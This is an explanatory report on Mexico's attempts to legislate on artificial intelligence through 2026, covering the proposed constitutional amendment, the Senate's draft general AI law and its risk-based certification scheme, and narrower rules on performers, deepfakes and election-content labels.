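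The laws in the seven states are evidence of a trend, but they are not seven general AI codes. "Synthetic content" includes fabricated images and recordings, and a state that punishes someone for making a fake sexual image is using its ordinary power over crime. Under the approach in the *Proceso* column, states would keep such laws even if Congress regulated the technology. The laws could still conflict, for example by defining a deepfake differently, and adding AI to fraction XVII would not by itself make them uniform. The figure of 32 regimes is a projection from these seven states.

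It is also unclear who counted the states. Reyes writes in *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that Jiménez credited the count to the Supreme Court, while Navarrete Lezama attributes it to Jiménez herself. He also reports that, according to her bill, the Court noted the lack of a federal framework while reviewing a state rule.

Direct Amparo 6/2025, the judgment that Jiménez cites by name, was a copyright case and did not concern a state rule or Congress's powers. An amparo is a suit in which a person asks a court for protection against an unconstitutional act by an authority. The published draft, SCJN's *Amparo Directo 6/2025* (2025), describes how Gerald García Báez gave Leonardo, an AI image generator, photographs of himself and instructions, then tried to register the resulting avatar. He asked the National Copyright Institute to recognise the program's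 moral rights, such as the right to be named as author, and his own right to exploit the work commercially.

The institute refused because federal copyright law defines an author as a natural person. A federal administrative court upheld the refusal in August 2024, and García Báez sought an amparo. The Supreme Court's Second Chamber took over the case because of its importance. Justice Lenia Batres Guadarrama's draft ruling proposed to deny him protection. The Chamber ruled unanimously that works generated autonomously by AI cannot be copyrighted, according to Basham's *Mexico’s Supreme Court Rules That Works Created by Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be* (2025). *Comentario a la sentencia dictada en el Amparo Directo 6/2025* (Hooper, Pliego and Guerrero, 2025) says the ruling was published on 28 August 2025 and was the first in Mexico to address the question clearly.

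Jiménez used the case to make a different point. According to Reyes, she quoted the Court as observing that three questions "lack an answer in any Mexican instrument": the use of protected works as training data, the ownership of inventions made with AI, and the enforcement of intellectual property rights against counterfeiting and cloning. Even if the Court made that remark, García Báez's claim did not depend on it. All three questions also concern intellectual property, on which Congress already legislates, so it could fill these gaps in federal law without amending Article 73.

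According to La Verdad, Jiménez also cited estimates that AI could add up to US$305 billion to Mexico's output by 2038. Navarrete Lezama reports that she claimed no constitution mentions AI, so Mexico's could be the first. Neither point is relevant to whether Congress needs the power. Her best argument is that an express clause would prevent years of litigation, which Sanmiguel had argued 18 months earlier.

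### How the extortion amendment became a general law

Congress recently completed the whole process for extortion in about five months. Extortion had been mainly a matter for the states, which defined and punished it differently. In July 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum proposed adding it to fraction XXI of Article 73, which lists crimes on which Congress must issue general laws. Both chambers passed the amendment in September, a majority of state congresses ratified it, and it took effect in October. Sheinbaum then sent Congress the general law itself. The deputies passed it, the Senate changed it, and the deputies accepted the changes in November.

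State ratification need not cause much delay. One state congress received a federal amendment on wages on 10 October 2024 and approved it five days later, according to CIPES's *Minutas Federales* (2026), the congress's list of federal amendments it has received.

The wording of the extortion amendment is also a useful precedent. Fraction XXI already provided for general laws, so adding extortion to its list of crimes was enough to create shared jurisdiction. Fraction XVII has no such provision. To follow the extortion model, Congress would have to write the sharing into the AI clause, as Velázquez Flores tried to do.

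A general law on AI would probably take longer to write than the one on extortion. Legislators already knew what extortion was, and they could use Mexico's general laws on crimes such as kidnapping and human trafficking as models. An AI law would need a new definition, a regulator and a division of tasks that no existing Mexican statute provides.

A lack of votes does not seem to have been the obstacle. Morena, the PVEM and the PT have 364 deputies, 30 more than the 334 needed for two thirds of the full chamber. In the Senate, where two thirds is 86 of 128 seats, the three parties won 83 in 2024 and reached 87 after several opposition senators changed sides. The two-thirds rule counts only members present, so absences can lower both thresholds.

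Morena's two-thirds majority depends on its allies, however. Either the PVEM or the PT could deprive it of that majority in the Chamber, and two defections would be enough in the Senate if everyone else attended. That would be a serious risk on most constitutional questions, but Morena could have sought opposition votes on this one, because PAN and MC legislators had filed nearly the same clause as Monreal and PRI deputies had joined Ávila Villegas's bill.

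Monreal's bill did not advance quickly, though Practice Source had expected it to because he led the largest group and the bill suited Sheinbaum's digital strategy. The delay was probably because the AI amendment was a lower priority for Sheinbaum. She sponsored the extortion amendment herself, but legislators sponsored all the versions of the AI amendment in the table, and more than a year after Monreal's bill she was still asking for a debate.

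### From Sheinbaum's call for debate to December 2026

The Chamber of Deputies formed a special commission on AI on 29 April 2026, according to the Diario de los Debates (2026). The Senate already had one under Rolando Zapata Bello, which had heard specialists and adopted a plan to strengthen the legal framework, Vocero reported. By then, the deputies' 2025 and January 2026 versions of the amendment had gone to the Constitutional Points Committee, which had issued no known report on them.

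On 19 June, Sheinbaum called for a broad discussion of AI and digital platforms to define the roles of the state and society, according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum plantea discutir el uso de inteligencia artificial y regulación de plataformas* (2026). Morena's deputies said they were ready. One of them, Claudia Rivera Vivanco, urged her colleagues to start on the committee report for a bill she had filed weeks earlier, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*.

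Monreal made a firmer promise on 21 July, when he wrote in an article on his website that regulating AI could not wait and would be a priority in the next ordinary session (Vázquez, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*). Jiménez filed her amendment about two weeks later, and the session opened on 1 September.

On 14 September, La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported from that session that a group of deputies would support Sheinbaum's call to act on AI once "the constitutional reform" had passed. La República's summary does not name the reform. It could be Jiménez's amendment, since she planned to amend Article 73 first and prepare the general law afterwards. It could also be the constitutional reform of elections that Sheinbaum had proposed in February, since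 the headline refers to AI in politics and AI was one of that reform's ten topics, according to the Gobierno de México's *Reforma Electoral* (2026). The phrase is therefore not evidence that Congress had approved, or was about to approve, the change to Article 73.

By 18 November, commentators in the press had still not settled what kind of AI law Mexico needed. In *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, López-Portillo (2026) called for a law that would protect citizens' rights, assign responsibility and encourage innovation without making the country dependent on foreign technology.

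As of 5 December 2026, Jiménez's amendment remains an initiative. No committee report is known for it or any earlier version, and no version has reached the state congresses. The session in which Monreal promised to give AI priority must end by 15 December. If it ends without a vote, the deputies' versions can still advance until the LXVI Legislature closes on 31 August 2027, when any that lack a committee report will lapse.

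## The drafts of 2025 and 2026, and the narrower AI rules that Congress took up

While the amendment to Article 73 was in committee, legislators kept drafting the AI law it was meant to authorise. The most detailed draft came from the Senate in April 2026. It would ban a list of harmful uses, require certificates for high-risk systems and create a National AI Authority. As of 5 December 2026, the draft is not known to have been formally filed. Congress did pass narrower AI rules, mainly to protect performers, under powers it already had.

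### The Senate commission and its draft

The Senate's AI commission, which Rolando Zapata Bello of the PRI chairs, wrote the draft. *From Data to Principles* (Garduño, 2025) describes six forums the commission held with about 80 experts between December 2024 and April 2025. By October 2025 Zapata was planning a general law with a national authority and risk levels like those of the EU AI Act. He also expected Congress to review at least 17 existing laws, including those on health, education and data protection.

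The commission's second-year work plan called the project a general law to regulate and promote the use of AI, Vocero reported. Yeidckol Polevnsky, a PT senator, wanted to start before each state wrote its own law. Zapata also promised a national AI strategy, a separate document to coordinate government, companies and universities.

Accounts differ on how long the preparation took. El Cronista mentions ten months of consultation, while Mexico News Daily's *Mexico gears up to regulate AI, with prison sentences for wrongful uses* reports Zapata's figures of 16 months and 72 specialists. Sixteen months is about the time between the first forum and April 2026.

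Accounts also conflict on how far the draft got. El Cronista wrote that the Senate had presented a bill. On 22 April, *Mexico's General AI Law, explained* (2026), a page by the Mexican AI infrastructure company Saptiva, said that senators from six parties had signed it and that it had reached the committee-report stage. But a day earlier, PYMNTS's *Mexico Moves Toward AI Rules That Could Put Violators Behind Bars* (2026) had described the Senate as still drafting it, and Mexico News Daily wrote that it had yet to be presented in the Senate.

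The later evidence supports the more cautious accounts. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide by lawyers at White & Case, reported on 21 May that the commission was developing a bill but had published no text. Journalists had evidently seen a working draft, since they quoted from it. In July a column reposted by Calibre800 said that the Senate was preparing a committee report. This could have been a report on bills already before the commission, with the commission's own text added. On 21 October the commission was still working on its proposal, according to Hoy Tamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, no committee report or vote on the draft is known.

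### Infractions, risk and certificates

The draft grades infractions by their seriousness. Saptiva gives these examples:

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Failing to make small updates to technical records; delivering non-essential information late | Minor administrative penalty |
| Serious | Skipping a required impact assessment; refusing information to auditors; operating without a required certificate | Fine and corrective measures |
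| Very serious | Sexual deepfakes without consent; deliberate electoral manipulation; mass surveillance without a court order; lethal autonomous systems without human oversight; fraud and impersonation | Criminal penalties |

El Cronista describes sanctions ranging from a public reprimand through fines and suspensions to the permanent closure of a service. It does not mention prison, but Saptiva, PYMNTS and Mexico News Daily do. The accounts are compatible if the new authority imposes the administrative sanctions and the criminal courts handle the worst cases. An administrative body could not send anyone to prison, so the final text would have to define the crimes and set the sentences.

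A separate scale sorts AI systems by risk, which, according to Saptiva, depends on where a system is used and what harm it could do to human rights, public health, national security, democracy, the environment or the economy. High-risk systems would need registration, an impact assessment, certification, audits and meaningful human oversight. Other systems would follow basic principles of safety, transparency and non-discrimination.

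The Canadian hiring program discussed under Monreal's bill would probably be high risk, because a biased ranking could violate applicants' rights. Its maker would need a certificate before a supermarket chain could use it. This resembles Monreal's requirement for prior permission but avoids its worst problem, since a photo filter or a payroll program would presumably need no certificate. However, later regulations would define much of what counts as high risk, so a company could not be sure of its duties from the law alone.

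The National AI Authority would issue certificates, impose sanctions, coordinate policy and report every year on emerging risks. It would have an advisory council and an observatory to detect bias against women and vulnerable groups. The Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency would provide technical support, and the federal science ministry would also have a role.

Saptiva warned that three bodies without a clear hierarchy could repeat the fragmentation once seen in telecommunications. It also objected that the authority could take 30 months to set up, and proposed setting it up in 12 months and giving it constitutional autonomy. If the certification duty began before the authority was set up, companies would need a document that nobody could yet issue. Saptiva has a commercial interest in another of its requests, a safe harbour for infrastructure providers certified in Mexico.

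The draft also recognises neurorights, on which the senators' 2023 amendment would have let Congress legislate. These rights would also protect personal identity and freedom of thought, according to El Cronista. They could apply, for example, to a headset that infers a worker's concentration from brain signals. Schools would have to teach the subject, and federal, state and municipal agencies would have to train their staff in the ethical use of AI.

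To encourage investment, the draft offers tax incentives, loans and guarantee funds, a national AI development fund and support for small businesses. It also provides for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test systems under temporary supervision. The tax incentives could cause a procedural problem, because Article 72 of the Constitution requires the Chamber of Deputies to debate tax bills first. The senators could avoid this problem by putting the incentives in a separate bill.

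### The dispute over free expression

The most contested offence, as quoted by PYMNTS, is "cognitive, political, electoral, or social manipulation" for illicit or undemocratic purposes. Víctor Ruiz, head of the cybersecurity firm SILIKN, objected that terms such as "cognitive manipulation" and "information risks" would leave the authorities too much room for interpretation, Mexico News Daily reported. Zapata replied that the draft would not censor opinions or criticism or punish lawful political communication.

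He was probably relying on a clause, quoted by Saptiva, that exempts political communication, advertising and the spreading of ideas if they are "in accordance with the law and democratic principles". This only partly answers Ruiz. Suppose a party uses AI to write thousands of personalised messages that play on voters' fear of crime. The exemption protects the party if the messages respect democratic principles, but the offence already depends on whether they do. The clause therefore gives the party little guidance on what it may send.

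Chambers describes two Supreme Court rulings on state laws that refer to AI. In one, the Court upheld Sinaloa's definition of AI in an offence involving sexual deepfakes. In the other, it held that laws are not dictionaries and may refer to AI in general terms. Both cases concerned the meaning of "artificial intelligence", so they do not settle the problem here, which is the meaning of "manipulation". That meaning determines whether someone has committed the offence.

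The draft is more precise about violence against women. According to Mexico News Daily, it prohibits altering images, audio or video to humiliate, harass or extort a woman, and designing AI systems mainly for cyberbullying or digital persecution. No consent would be valid for sexual deepfakes of minors. A similar list of electoral practices, such as faking a candidate's voice, would address much of Ruiz's criticism.

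### The Jiménez, Guerra and Ruiz bills

Three bills that legislators did file cover many of the same subjects. The oldest is the Federal Law for the Ethical, Sovereign and Inclusive Development of AI. Gabriela Jiménez of Morena signed it, according to the parliamentary gazette of 30 April 2025 (Cámara de Diputados, *Anexo II-1-2*, 2025), and Morrison Foerster dates its introduction to 22 April. The bill would classify systems by risk and create a National AI Council and a National Algorithmic Audit Platform. Morrison Foerster still lists it as a draft. Jiménez has since changed her approach, and her 2026 amendment would lead to a general law instead.

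Juanita Guerra Mena of the PVEM, secretary of Zapata's commission, chose a general law from the start. *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025), proposed on 3 December 2025, would regulate AI in both the public and private sectors. There is no known committee report on it. In October 2026 she said that the Senate should hear from specialists before deciding what companies and institutions must do, which suggests that she did not expect her bill to settle the question.

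On 11 February 2026, Karina Ruiz Ruiz of Morena filed a bill for a third type of statute, a national law (ley nacional). This usually means a single set of rules that both federal and state authorities apply, such as the national code of criminal procedure. Such laws normally rest on an express clause in the Constitution. *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026) opens by citing Articles 71, 72 and 135, which cover the right to file bills, the legislative process and constitutional amendments, but do not give Congress power over AI.

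Her bill would make a new agency under the science ministry the regulator, according to Chambers. Like the current telecommunications regulator, the agency would answer to the president. Chambers mentions no risk classes in the bill. mitú's *Mexico Is Regulating AI Before Things Get Worse* reports that developers would have to analyse risks, adopt data-governance and security plans, and review their safeguards periodically. The bill would ban deceptive data practices, profiling for political persecution and subliminal manipulation, and it too covers neurorights.

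According to Basham, the Senate referred the bill to its legislative studies committee and Zapata's commission. Basham cautioned that regulating AI before people fully understand its consequences could be counterproductive. There is no known committee report on this bill either.

The deputies also considered combining their proposals. In La Verdad's *Morena impulsa ley de IA* (25 June 2026), Jiménez said that a new law would incorporate bills by Monreal and Eruviel Ávila. It would require humans to make final decisions and people affected by AI-based decisions to be notified. She had not settled the penalties.

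### The consultations of autumn 2026

The Senate discussion that Hoy Tamaulipas reported on 21 October took place at "MeetUp Claude: IA y Sociedad", an event named after the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Zapata said legislators had to understand the technology before regulating it. He expected AI to have capabilities by 2030 that are hard to imagine today, so any bill would need regular updating.

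The outside speakers named in the report all came from companies. Ricardo Lira de la Vega, Claude's representative in Mexico, argued that rules from countries such as the United States and Japan would not necessarily suit Mexico. Alejandro Zárate of Santander México described uses of AI in fraud prevention and lending. Juan Pablo Rojas of the education company Platzi urged employers to train workers instead of assuming that AI would replace them. Adrián Alcántara of Doctoralia México, an online medical platform, said that AI could fill in patient records and free doctors' time, but wanted clear limits to protect personal information.

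Zapata replied that the commission was considering contributions from specialists, companies and academics, but he made no reported commitment on any particular request. Alcántara's request was the easiest to turn into a legal rule, since the law could limit who sees a patient's record and for what purpose.

On 24 November, Lidia Camacho, president of the Mexican Academy of Communication, announced that the academy had made 58 proposals on an AI bill in the Senate. Twelve academics worked on the review with the academy's legal advisory council, according to Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026), which does not describe the proposals. The academy's other work in 2026 suggests an interest in the dispute over free expression. It took public positions on free speech and the murders of journalists, and it sent the telecommunications regulator recommendations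 on audience rights and editorial freedom. The Senate is not known to have replied to the proposals.

The academy also joined a discussion of a separate bill, which deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were still preparing as of 24 November. Neither the type of law nor its proposed regulator is publicly known.

### Performers, dubbing and industrial property

Pedro Salazar, a constitutional scholar at the National Autonomous University, counted about 200 AI initiatives in recent years, of which around 70 were pending in April 2026. Chambers reports that he thought only one had advanced significantly. It protected performers from unauthorised uses of their voices and images.

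The president sent that bill to Congress on 23 February 2026, according to FisherBroyles' *Mexico Advances Landmark Reforms to Federal Labor Law and Federal Copyright Law* (2026). The deputies' culture and cinema committee approved it with changes. The full chamber passed it on 7 April and the Senate on 15 April, and it became law on 14 May.

Employment contracts must now state the conditions and payment for using a performer's image or voice through AI, according to Morrison Foerster. Certain kinds of cloning or impersonation also require a prior written agreement. A studio that hires an actor for one advertisement therefore can't assume it may use her recordings to generate another.

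El Cronista reported that the Mexican Internet Association supported a balance between creators and technology but warned that the bill's wording could harm innovation and legal certainty. Congress did not need to settle whether it had power over AI in general, because fraction X of Article 73 already covers labour law and fraction XXV covers copyright.

A new film law went further by requiring human performers for the dubbing of foreign films and audiovisual works into Spanish or Mexico's Indigenous languages, mitú reports. The Senate approved the law with 87 votes in April 2026 to replace a 1992 statute, according to Audiovisual Authors. The dubbing rule restricts performers as well as studios. An actor may license a clone of her voice for an advertisement, but a studio could not use the clone to dub a foreign film even with her consent. Congress's power over the film industry, also in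 fraction X, provides a clear basis for the rule.

Congress also amended the industrial property law in April 2026. Chambers explains that existing infringements, such as unfair competition and misuse of trademarks or trade secrets, now expressly include acts committed through AI. The industrial property institute can investigate on its own initiative, whereas Madero's 2023 bill had made enforcement depend on a complaint.

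### Sexual images made with AI

Congress has made less progress on criminal penalties. An April 2025 bill would amend the federal criminal code to punish certain deceptive manipulations of audiovisual content and unlawful uses of facial or biometric data. Morrison Foerster still lists it as a draft. There is no known federal offence specifically for making sexual images with AI.

Victims already have some protection, however. Since 2021 the federal code has punished sharing an adult's intimate sexual images without consent with three to six years in prison. The same penalty applies when the images actually show someone other than the person identified in them, which can cover a deepfake. But that provision punishes distribution, so it may not apply to someone who makes a fake image and keeps it.

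Some states have their own rules. Besides Sinaloa's deepfake offence, a Quintana Roo provision can increase the penalty for other crimes when they involve the use of AI. A draft Supreme Court ruling would have struck it down but failed to win the required majority, so the provision remains in force.

The federal bill rests on fraction XXI of Article 73, which lets Congress define federal crimes, but that power would not make one definition apply to every case in the states. Congress would need a general law for that, and the list of crimes such laws can cover, to which Congress added extortion, does not include sexual deepfakes of adults. The Senate draft would therefore probably need a further amendment for its deepfake offence to replace the states' own rules.

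### Labels for election content

Sheinbaum's 2026 electoral reform proposed amending Article 41 of the Constitution to require anyone who issued election-related content altered with AI "or any other technology" to label it. Broadcasters and digital platforms would have shared responsibility for detecting unlabelled material and preventing its spread. The package would also have banned bots during campaigns and given the National Electoral Institute more power to monitor social media and suspend offending campaigns, according to mitú.

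The wording on technology was too broad. It would have covered a candidate who brightened a photograph or added subtitles to a speech, although neither change would deceive anyone. If all such material carried a label, voters would find it harder to notice the label on a fabricated confession. A rule limited to realistic depictions of events that never happened would have addressed the main danger better.

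The reform failed in the Chamber of Deputies in March 2026, when Morena could not get a two-thirds majority. It would also have changed how Mexico elects its legislators and funds its parties, so disagreement over labels was not the main reason it failed.

Congress could still require labels through an ordinary law. Fraction XXIX-U of Article 73 already lets it issue general laws on elections, and fraction XVII covers broadcasting and the internet. Morrison Foerster reports that a bill introduced on 18 March 2026 would require broadcasters, digital platforms and certain generative AI systems to label AI-generated content, but it remains a draft. Even if Congress passed it now, it would probably come too late to impose new campaign rules for the June 2027 federal elections, because Article 105 forbids fundamental changes to electoral law once the electoral process has begun.
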